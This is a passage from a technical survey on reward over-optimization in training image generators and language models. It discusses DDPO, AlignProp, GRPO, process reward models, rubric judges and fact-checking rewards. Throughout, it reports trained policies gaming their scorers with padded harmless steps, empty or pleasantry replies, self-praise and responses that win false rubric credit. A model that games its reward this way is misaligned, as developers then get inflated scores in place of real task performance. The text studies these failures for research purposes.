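DDPO training makes the random nudges that preceded a high-scoring image more likely. It obtains one number for the whole image, while training through a differentiable scorer obtains a slope for every pixel value, of which a 512-by-512 color image has 786,432. But the scorer must be differentiable or have a differentiable stand-in. Clark and colleagues, for example, rewrote the JPEG compression algorithm in differentiable form so that they could reward images for being easy to compress.

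### How much faster the derivative is

Clark and colleagues compared the methods on a predictor that rates images for beauty from 1 to 10, using 45 animal names as prompts. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. They report that DRaFT maximized the same kind of score more than 200 times faster. AlignProp's developers report that it needed 25 times less data than DDPO and converged sooner on the same four processors. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), a survey, attributes the advantage to more direct use of gradients.

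The size of the gap depends partly on how well the developer tunes the sampled method. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made DDPO learn faster from the same scores by raising the number of weight updates per round from 2 to 100, as reported in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. Sampled methods have also improved since. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, a survey by Liu, He and Li (2026), lists three that train about 20 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO, the 2025 adaptation of GRPO to image generators. They do this by changing the update rule, without using the scorer's derivative. The 2023 ratios therefore reflect particular programs of that year more than a lasting difference between the two routes.

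### What over-optimized images look like

In Clark and colleagues' runs on the beauty score, images improved at first and then collapsed into near copies of one high-scoring picture. Training on HPSv2 made images more colorful and less like photographs. Some models produced rich detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. When the reward favored images that are hard to compress, long training filled the images with fine texture and gave an octopus more than eight arms.

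One experiment by Clark and colleagues comes close to the case of a faint texture that raises a score by mistake. They trained the generator through an image classifier's derivative so that the classifier would label pictures for the prompt "mouse" as "cat". The animals kept nearly the same shape but took on catlike textures. Researchers already knew that such classifiers rely heavily on texture, and the derivative led the generator directly to this weakness. The experiment used only the differentiable route, so we can't tell from it whether sampling would have found the same weakness with more effort.

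AlignProp and DDPO limited over-optimization by stopping training early, which depends on someone inspecting the images. Clark and colleagues compared early stopping with a penalty on KL divergence and with shrinking the added LoRA weights after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. Shrinking the weights worked best when they trained on HPSv2 and used PickScore, another scorer built from human choices, as an approximate gold measure.

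Their results also show that some of the gain from training on one scorer carries over to another. A model trained on PickScore raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.288, while the best ordinary public generator in their comparison scored 0.279. Training directly on HPSv2 with the same method raised the HPSv2 score by more than four times as much. The extra gain may come partly from exploitation and partly from real differences in what the two scorers measure. Agreement between the scorers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both are versions of the same image model and could share blind spots.

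### The two routes at equal reward

A faster optimizer reaches every score sooner, including scores it can reach only by exploiting a blind spot in the scorer. After equal training time, images from AlignProp could therefore look worse than images from DDPO even if the derivative did nothing except save time. The speed comparisons by Clark and colleagues and in the AlignProp paper measure only how quickly the training score rose, so they can't show whether the derivative does more than that.

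Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the beauty score with AlignProp, with DDPO at 2 and at 100 updates per round, and with a new method of their own. To compare the methods at equal reward, they examined images from each model once its average score was about 7, using the same random seed throughout. They found that AlignProp and DDPO had the same fault, with each producing images that were very similar in style, background and sunlight. This suggests that training on the score alone, as DDPO does, produces much the same result as training on the score's derivative, as AlignProp does.

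They also plotted the training score against other judges' scores, so readers can compare methods at any level of reward. On these plots, updating DDPO more frequently led to more over-optimization. DDPO received the same kind of feedback from the same judge at both settings, so the difference must come from how the program used the feedback. Two runs can therefore reach the same training score with different amounts of over-optimization, which complicates the idea of a "faster optimizer". For the same reason, a gap between AlignProp and DDPO at equal reward wouldn't by itself show that the derivative was responsible.

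In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning methods as needing more samples than other approaches but being less prone to over-optimization. Comparing their images at equal scores gives little support to the claim about over-optimization. But the comparison uses only one old generator, a short list of prompts, and learned scorers instead of human raters, and it doesn't hold the KL divergence fixed.

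Their own method bears on density too. It gives every denoising step a separate reward:

$$\mathcal{T}_\phi(x_t, c) = R(x_0, c) - \mathcal{R}_\phi(x_t, c),$$

which is the finished image's score minus a learned prediction made from the unfinished image. The method updates the weights as often as the faster version of DDPO, yet it kept the other judges' scores higher at the same training score. Here denser feedback went with less exploitation. Resetting the most active parts of the learned predictor from time to time reduced exploitation further, while resetting its inactive parts made exploitation worse. The extra rewards come from a new component that changes during training, so this result doesn't isolate density any more than the AlignProp comparison isolates the derivative.

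### Exploitation in current generators, without the derivative

Many researchers have since used GRPO to train image generators. In a survey, Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO since mid-2025. Reward hacking is one of the survey's main topics, even though most of these methods never differentiate the scorer. Training on scorers that rate beauty or human preference tends to produce oversaturated colors and extreme contrast, while training on scorers that check whether an image matches its prompt tends to produce deformed objects, including lettering distorted to score well with a text-reading program.

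Sampling can even create a way to exploit the scorer that differentiable training doesn't need. Flow-GRPO adds random noise during generation to get different images from one prompt, and some of it can remain in the finished picture. According to work described by Liu and colleagues, scorers can mistake this leftover noise for fine texture and reward it. The remedy is a sampler that still explores but leaves less noise in the image.

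In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured over-optimization in training that doesn't use the scorer's derivative. They used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write legible text in images, with a text-reading program supplying the reward. The table shows this reward, a held-out preference score called HPSv3, and a measure of how much images from the same prompt differ.

| Training | Steps | Text accuracy (rewarded) | HPSv3 (held out) | Variety |
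|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 600 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| The same, with a small KL penalty on every image | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 |

Training with ordinary GRPO made the text in the images almost entirely accurate, but the held-out score and the variety of the images fell. The images also became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Rewarding the correct placement and number of objects had a larger effect, raising the rewarded score from 0.63 to 0.95 while HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 6.73. Each of these judges measures one narrow attribute, so the damage is partly to qualities they don't measure. For example, an accurate text reader would still give a high score to an ugly sign with legible letters.

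Dividing by the standard deviation appears to cause only part of the problem. In the table, removing the division recovered about an eighth of the lost HPSv3 score and a third of the lost variety, whereas the same change prevented the collapse in Yu's length-penalty experiment.

He and colleagues' method, GARDO, concentrates on rewards that look untrustworthy. Let $w(R(x))$ be the share of images in a batch that image $x$ outranks according to scorer $R$. With $\tilde R$ as the training reward and $\hat R_1, \dots, \hat R_K$ as other scorers, the uncertainty of an image is

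$$\mathcal{U}(x) = w(\tilde R(x)) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w(\hat R_k(x)).$$

In GARDO, He and colleagues used two other scorers, one for beauty and one for human preference. An image that outranks 95% of its batch on text accuracy, but only 20% and 30% on the other two, has an uncertainty of 0.70, which is 0.95 minus the average of 0.20 and 0.30. GARDO applies a KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of each batch. The penalty pulls the policy back toward a reference model, which GARDO periodically replaces with a recent copy of the policy. GARDO also increases the advantage of good images that differ from others in their group.

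At a text accuracy of 0.92, GARDO had a held-out score of 9.75, compared with 8.32 for GRPO without the division. Two policies can therefore earn the same reward but differ greatly in damage that the reward doesn't measure, even when neither uses a derivative. Without the bonus for variety, the held-out score was 9.22, so the selective penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. A small penalty on every image protected the held-out score at least as well, but text accuracy reached only 0.86 in the same number of steps.

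GARDO measures uncertainty as disagreement between scorers, but scorers can disagree without any of them being wrong. A plain image with perfect lettering may deserve a high score from the text reader and a low one for beauty. An error that all three scorers share would produce no disagreement. He and colleagues also use the two extra scorers as evaluation measures, so HPSv3 is a cleaner check.

Developers still use the scorer's gradient in other ways. Liu and colleagues describe Euphonium, a video method that adds the gradient to each generation step during reinforcement learning and converges 1.66 times faster. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) lists several methods that use a differentiable scorer to adjust part of the generator's input for a single image, without changing the generator's weights. Clark and colleagues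 tested an early version that adjusts the initial noise and found it about 60 times slower than ordinary generation. In such methods, the gradient can lead to one of the scorer's blind spots without any training.

### A judge's gradients for text

Language models write in discrete tokens, so a judge's gradients can't pass through the policy's choice of words as simply as they pass through pixels. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradients only to divide the reward for an accepted answer among its tokens. The judge still makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to accept the answer.

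The judge reads a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric, and returns a verdict $z$. Inside the judge, each token $t$ of the answer is a list of numbers $e_t$, called its embedding. One backward pass gives the derivative of the verdict's log-probability with respect to each embedding. The program then computes

$$b_t = e_t^\top \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, o, c), \qquad r_t = r\, \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)},$$

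where $x$ is the question, $o$ the answer, $c$ the criterion, $r$ the reward for meeting it, and $\tau$ a setting that controls how unevenly the program divides the reward. The value $b_t$ estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict. The shares add up to $r$, so the answer's total reward stays the same, and a criterion that the judge finds unmet earns nothing. The derivative stops at the judge's copy of the answer. The policy receives only the numbers $r_t$ and learns from them through a version of GRPO that gives each token its own advantage.

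A token's advantage depends on the reward from that token to the end of the answer, compared with the average over all tokens in the group. Suppose an accepted answer has four tokens whose shares of the reward are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The remaining rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. If every answer in the group has these shares, the average is 0.575, and training makes the first two tokens more likely and the last two less likely. Under ordinary GRPO, a group in which every answer passes is a tie and produces no update, but here it produces one. If a confident phrase persuades the judge to accept a bad answer and receives most of the credit, training reinforces the phrase and the words leading up to it more precisely than a single reward for the whole answer would.

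Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained three small language models on medical and scientific questions, using a frozen copy of each starting model as its judge. Two larger models graded the results. Grad2Reward beat ordinary GRPO in all 24 comparisons across the three models, four sets of questions and two graders. GRPO needed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many steps to reach the same scores. The table shows one grader's scores for the smallest model, including versions that split the reward among tokens according to the size of each token's gradient, ignoring its direction.

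| Reward | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| One reward per answer (GRPO) | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Divided by gradient size, L1 norm | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Divided by gradient size, L2 norm | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

When Zhang, Lu and colleagues compare these versions, they list the untrained model's scores as those of ordinary GRPO, which makes every dense reward look much better than a single one. If that row instead uses the GRPO scores from their main results, as above, the versions based on gradient size do better than GRPO on two sets of questions and worse on the other two. Making the reward denser did not reliably help, and the gain came from dividing it in a way that better matched what the judge had relied on.

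The study did not measure exploitation directly. Its main results don't compare the training judge's verdicts with the outside graders' scores as training goes on, and they give no false-positive rate. The higher scores from two outside graders are evidence that the policies learned more than how to score well with their own judge, but those graders used the same kind of rubric and could miss whatever it omits. Replacing the smallest model's judge with a far larger one raised the model's HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9. If weaknesses peculiar to the small judge had badly distorted training, a better judge should have helped more. The results are less reassuring on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions with fixed correct answers. The policy trained with Grad2Reward scored 26.1% and the one trained with ordinary GRPO scored 24.7%, both close to the roughly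 25% expected from guessing.

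## Scoring by parts: reasoning steps and rubric criteria

Grad2Reward divides a fixed reward among the tokens of an answer, so adding tokens does not add reward. With most other dense rewards, the judge scores the parts of an output first, and the training program then combines those scores into a total. The total depends on the combining rule as well as on the judge, and a bad rule can make the total exploitable even when the judge is accurate.

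### Adding up the steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually by whether the step is correct. Training one requires solutions with a label for every step, such as those in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions whose steps people labeled by hand.

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the return, which is the sum of the rewards from that point on. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write it as

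$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward for the action at time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. For language models, developers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1, so the return is a plain sum. This suits a game in which the player is supposed to collect points. It suits mathematics badly, since a proof with twenty correct steps is no better than one with ten.

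Suppose a PRM scores each step from 0 to 1. The four steps of a correct solution score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. A harmless step, such as restating the question or announcing a plan, scores 0.95 because nothing in it is wrong. The table compares five responses under four rules. The clipped sum adds 0 for a step that scores 0.7 or more, and subtracts the difference from 0.7 for a step that scores less.

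| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum | Clipped sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct four-step solution | 3.3 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0 |
| The same solution plus six harmless steps | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Six harmless steps and no solution | 5.7 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Solution whose third step is badly wrong (0.1) | 2.7 | 0.68 | 0.10 | −0.6 |
| The same wrong solution plus six harmless steps | 8.4 | 0.84 | 0.10 | −0.6 |

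Under the sum, six harmless steps score 5.7, while solving the problem scores 3.3. A bonus of 1 for a correct final answer would raise the solution only to 4.3. The sum also lets a few high-scoring steps make up for a wrong one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this bias, and the last row illustrates it. The exploit comes from adding the scores rather than from any PRM error, because the harmless steps are correct.

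A 2024 study of reward design at training time for language-model reasoning observed this kind of padding and tried two remedies, clipping the step scores and taking differences between them. Clipping works as in the last column, where extra steps earn nothing. One way to take differences is to subtract the next step's score from each step's own. The later scores then cancel out of the return:

$$(r_t - r_{t+1}) + (r_{t+1} - r_{t+2}) + \dots + r_n = r_t.$$

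Each step's credit is its own score, however many steps follow. But neither remedy rewards the policy for finishing the problem. In the table, the correct solution and the six harmless steps have the same clipped sum, so the developer still needs a separate reward for the final answer.

### Crediting the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, start from a mismatch. Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions typically rank each solution by its lowest step score, yet reinforcement learning adds the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well. If step $w$ has the lowest score, then

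$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

The worst step and every step leading up to it receive the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. The training program approximates this by multiplying each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score, and then adding as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\, r_i.$$

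A small $T$ puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. Cheng and colleagues set it to 0.1 for training.

They illustrate the difference with a nine-step response from a training run, in which three steps of thinking aloud precede six steps of a flawed solution. Before any baseline, the sum gives the thinking steps advantages of about 2.5, 1.6 and 0.8, and all six solution steps negative advantages. The policy therefore learns to think aloud and avoid solving. Under the minimum rule, all nine steps become less likely, with the largest reduction at the first error.

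Cheng and colleagues trained three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for one of them, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | about 30% at step 80 |
| Step scores, minimum rule | 49.3% |
| Yes-or-no check of the final answer | 48.3% |
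| Minimum rule, plus the check on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training collapsed at step 25 when the scores were summed. With the minimum, the model learned about as much from the same PRM as it did from having every answer checked, and it reached a given accuracy on one of the tests in roughly 30% as many training steps. The judge and the density of the feedback were the same in both cases, so the early collapse must come from the rule for combining the scores.

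The mixed reward's lead is less secure. It comes from a single test, on which the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, all three averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. However, the mixed reward also led by 2 to 3 points for the other two base models. All these scores except the one for the sum come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show what happened later in training.

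With the minimum rule and no answer checks, reward hacking began at training step 270. The step reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the PRM alone. The policies had learned to reply with an irrelevant pleasantry or with nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scores each step without seeing whether another follows, and a pleasantry contains no error. The third row of the example shows the same weakness. Taking the minimum prevents extra steps from raising the reward, but any difficult step could lower it, so the safest response attempts none. Checking the final answers of about 800 problems reduced this hacking, because a pleasantry fails the check.

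A third exploit came from the baseline, the amount the program subtracts to measure whether a result is above average. In one version, the program subtracted the average step reward of the other responses once for every step, so a response with more steps lost more for the same total reward. The policy learned to write its whole solution as one step. Subtracting the baseline by token and dividing by a fixed maximum length removed the incentive to do this.

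The yes-or-no check also had a weakness. In a run with doubled step scores, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that the check accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving zero reward to responses that a repetition detector caught did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. The doubled step scores may have contributed, so we can't tell from this run what would have happened with the check alone.

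*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which also used PURE's rule, reports that reward hacking still ended some runs early. One base model learned to exploit both PRMs it was trained with, each in a different way. This suggests that once the rule for combining scores stops encouraging padding, the judge's particular weaknesses determine which exploits the policy finds.

DeepSeek relied on rewards that a program can verify to train its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek's report on the model lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt, and they cite the report when they warn that rewards from a neural network can lead to reward hacking. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), adds that developers have no settled definition of a single step and that step labels are expensive to collect. According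 to the survey, PRMs often do better than whole-answer reward models at choosing among finished solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and noisy step scores may lead to severe hacking. PURE's results support DeepSeek's caution about using a PRM alone, but they show that a PRM can speed up learning when a program checks some final answers.

### Many verdicts, one total

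A rubric is a list of criteria for an answer, such as "mentions the main side effects", each of which the judge marks as met or unmet. The reward is a weighted sum of these yes-or-no verdicts. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge considers criterion $k$ met and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight, then

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

With 26 equally weighted criteria, the reward has 27 possible values, and ordinary GRPO applies it to the whole answer. Bansal and colleagues found that an expert rubric improved the search queries in their experiments, but they did not look for exploitation in detail.

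In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one in each field. Their gold standard was a panel of three leading language models from different companies, which marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both fields.

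Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, well over a third of the new credit was already false at the first checkpoint, so the policy did not need long training to reach the judge's blind spots. Larger policies showed the same pattern, and the false share in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Training with the weak judge still improved the model at first. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277.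 With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

The 53,447 cases of false credit fell into three groups of similar size. In 36%, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on topic but did not make the required claim. Language models sorted the cases, so the boundaries are rough. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. The policy learned to trigger the judge's ordinary mistakes in yes-or-no verdicts more often. For criteria that ask for several things at once, finer feedback might even help, because a judge that marks each requirement separately has less opportunity to give full credit for a partial success.

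In a separate check, the strong judge matched the marks of medical and scientific experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15 to 28% may reflect errors by the panel. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion reduces that risk. Each configuration also had only one training run.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem that Mahmoud and colleagues investigated. The panel compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but the same three judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't use it.

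| Quality, rated 1 to 7 without a rubric | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely cause. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% went to criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell slightly. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric, so we don't know how much a better one would help. In one set of comparisons,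 using the strong judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 for medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 for scientific ones.

The mechanism resembles padding with harmless steps. An extra paragraph can satisfy another presence criterion and can rarely make the answer fail one it already meets. The total can't exceed 1, which limits the gain, but an untrained model meets only about a quarter of the 26 criteria, so its score can still rise a lot.

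### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training, researchers can't see exactly where a judge's blind spots are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a testbed, CHERRL, in which they plant one themselves. One judge scores an answer against its rubric on a scale from 0 to 1. A second checks for a chosen feature, and the program adds a bonus if the feature is there:

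$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The policy trains on the biased total, while the researchers track the two parts separately. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, so an answer with the feature and half the rubric's points got the same total as a perfect answer without it.

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on two tasks, each with four planted preferences. They defined the start of hacking as the step when the bonus clearly inflated the average reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

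| Task | Planted preference | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Polite closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Particular wording | 91 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Particular wording | 116 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
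| Following instructions | Polite closing phrases | none | – |
| Medical questions | Three-part format | none | – |

The bonus has only two values, so an answer that nearly has the feature gets nothing extra. The policy still found the exploit in six of eight settings, without gradually rising rewards to guide it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two features were too rare in their tasks for the policy to discover in the time available. That would be consistent with how policy gradient training works, since it reinforces only sampled outputs.

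The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the same odds for unsuccessful answers. Features with ratios near or above 1 mostly spread early, while self-praise, which was more common in unsuccessful answers, took longest. One explanation is that training on the real task spreads any feature that accompanies good answers, and the bonus then drives further increases. This pattern is only plausible, because it rests on six single runs.

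Raising the bonus $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start earlier, at step 70 instead of 133 for wording in medical answers and at step 262 instead of 316 for the three-part format. But a larger bonus did not make the format spread faster once hacking had begun. At every bonus size, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers. Even when asked to use this format, the model succeeded in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

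The exploit that took longest to appear did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without the planted bonus for self-praise raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1. On an instruction-following test, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without the bonus and fell to 23.7 with it. But on Arena-Hard, a general test that also uses a language model as judge, the instruction-following model trained with the bonus scored 10.5, and the one trained without it scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may also score self-praise higher. If so, a developer who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

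### Choosing a rule for a rubric

The minimum rule helped with reasoning steps but would fail for rubrics. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, but an answer that omits one of 26 recommended points may still be good. The minimum of yes-or-no verdicts is 1 only when every verdict is yes, so nearly every answer would score 0 and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

A different rule could treat some criteria as conditions that an answer must meet to score at all. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria that ask for content and one that forbids false claims, all with equal weight. A short, accurate answer covers five of the nine points, and a long answer covers eight but contains a false claim. The weighted sum gives the short answer 0.6 and the long one 0.8. Multiplying the share of content covered by the verdict on accuracy instead gives the short answer 0.56 and the long one 0. The judge's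 verdicts are the same under both rules, so which answer the policy will imitate depends only on the rule. HERO protects its checker's verdict in a similar way when it ranks mathematics answers. However, the condition makes the total depend heavily on one verdict, and judging whether a medical answer is free of false claims is among the harder tasks for a judge.

Other proposals change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every training step so that the policy does not repeatedly optimize the same list. It measures exploitation much as Mahmoud and colleagues do, by comparing the training judge with a stronger judge from another model family. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in a rubric before training. Repair is the more direct answer to the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. Leaving out criteria at random may make it harder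 to tailor answers to a particular list, but a fault that no criterion mentions is still not penalized.

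## One fact-checker used as a rating and as a yes-or-no test

An overseer can refuse any reward to an answer that contains a false claim, rather than treating false claims as one criterion among many. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen and colleagues trained language models on that condition alone and compared it with graded measures of factual accuracy. Their study comes close to a direct test of the argument about smooth feedback. In one comparison, the same model checks answers against the same kind of evidence, and the main difference is whether it returns a yes-or-no verdict or a rating.

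Many developers already limit rewards to two values because they expect this to reduce hacking, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They add that an imperfect checker still accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones.

### Contradictions and supported claims

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two public reasoning models with about 8 and 4 billion parameters. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, kept those that call for checkable facts, and stored up to ten web pages for each. To score a response, the program retrieves eight passages from the stored pages by keyword. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the response with the passages and looks for contradictions:

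$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if it finds no contradiction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This check withholds the whole reward for a single contradiction, but it doesn't penalize omissions or claims that the passages don't mention.

The main graded alternative was VeriScore, in which a language model splits the response into small factual claims and labels each one supported, contradicted or inconclusive. The simplest version of the reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

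A policy can raise this share by making one safe claim and stopping. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which adapted VeriScore for reinforcement learning, therefore takes the amount of detail into account, and it warns that true but irrelevant statements can still inflate the result. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes the reward as combining the supported share, the number of supported claims and a relevance rating from a language model. The relevance rating may do little to discourage filler. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran a reward of this type and found that the reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography, because the factual term outweighed the relevance term. However, filler appeared in about two fifths of the long responses from every method that answers at length, so it isn't unique to models trained on that reward.

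The next table applies the simple rewards to an invented response with ten claims. The evidence supports four of the claims and contradicts one. The third column rounds VeriScore to yes or no at 0.5. The fourth gives the share of claims that the evidence does not contradict, which Chen and colleagues also tried as a reward.

| Response | VeriScore | VeriScore cut at 0.5 | Share not contradicted | Yes-or-no contradiction check |
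|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims: 4 supported, 1 contradicted, 5 inconclusive | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The same, plus five true but irrelevant claims | 0.60 | 1 | 0.93 | 0 |
| The original without the contradicted claim | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One safe claim and nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Padding raises every reward except the contradiction check, which changes only when the false claim is removed. But the nearly empty answer in the last row gets the maximum score on all four.

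### What the training changed

In this literature, a hallucination is an unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Chen and colleagues measured hallucination in long responses as the share of unsupported claims, and in short answers as the share of questions answered wrongly. They ran ten other tests to see whether the models remained useful. One was AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares each reply with a reference reply and the score corrects for length. They also trained models on a general judge's ratings of response quality.

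| Model and reward | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| General judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Yes-or-no check | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| General judge | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3 | 56.7 |
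| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Yes-or-no check | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

For the larger model, the two factuality rewards reduced long-form hallucination by similar amounts, but its AlpacaEval score fell 12.5 points with VeriScore and less than one point with the yes-or-no check. Because the reductions were similar, this is close to a comparison at the same gold measure. The smaller model's score fell only 3.3 points with VeriScore, so the direction of the drop is consistent but its size is uncertain.

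The policy trained on the yes-or-no check for contradictions did slightly better on the long-form test than the one trained on VeriScore, even though the test favored VeriScore. Chen and colleagues used the same instructions for extracting and verifying claims in VeriScore training and in the test, so the test measured almost exactly what VeriScore rewarded. The yes-or-no check also gave the policy enough signal to learn from without partial credit, contrary to what we would expect from the fifth premise. One reason may be that the check is lenient about claims that the passages don't cover. If a response had needed support for every claim, few would have passed at the start of training.

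Most runs lasted about 2,000 steps, though Chen and colleagues stopped VeriScore training at 1,000 because further training lowered the scores on the usefulness tests. With another 1,000 steps, VeriScore might have reduced hallucination more and lost more on AlpacaEval. Because they used those tests to decide when to stop, the tests are no longer a fully withheld gold measure. Stopping early probably made VeriScore look better on AlpacaEval, so it can't explain the drop.

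The number of levels in a reward determines little by itself. The general judge gave a graded reward, but training on it left AlpacaEval unchanged and increased long-form hallucination. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to elaboration. The policy learned to meet the judge's criteria, in which accuracy had little weight.

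### Leaving things out

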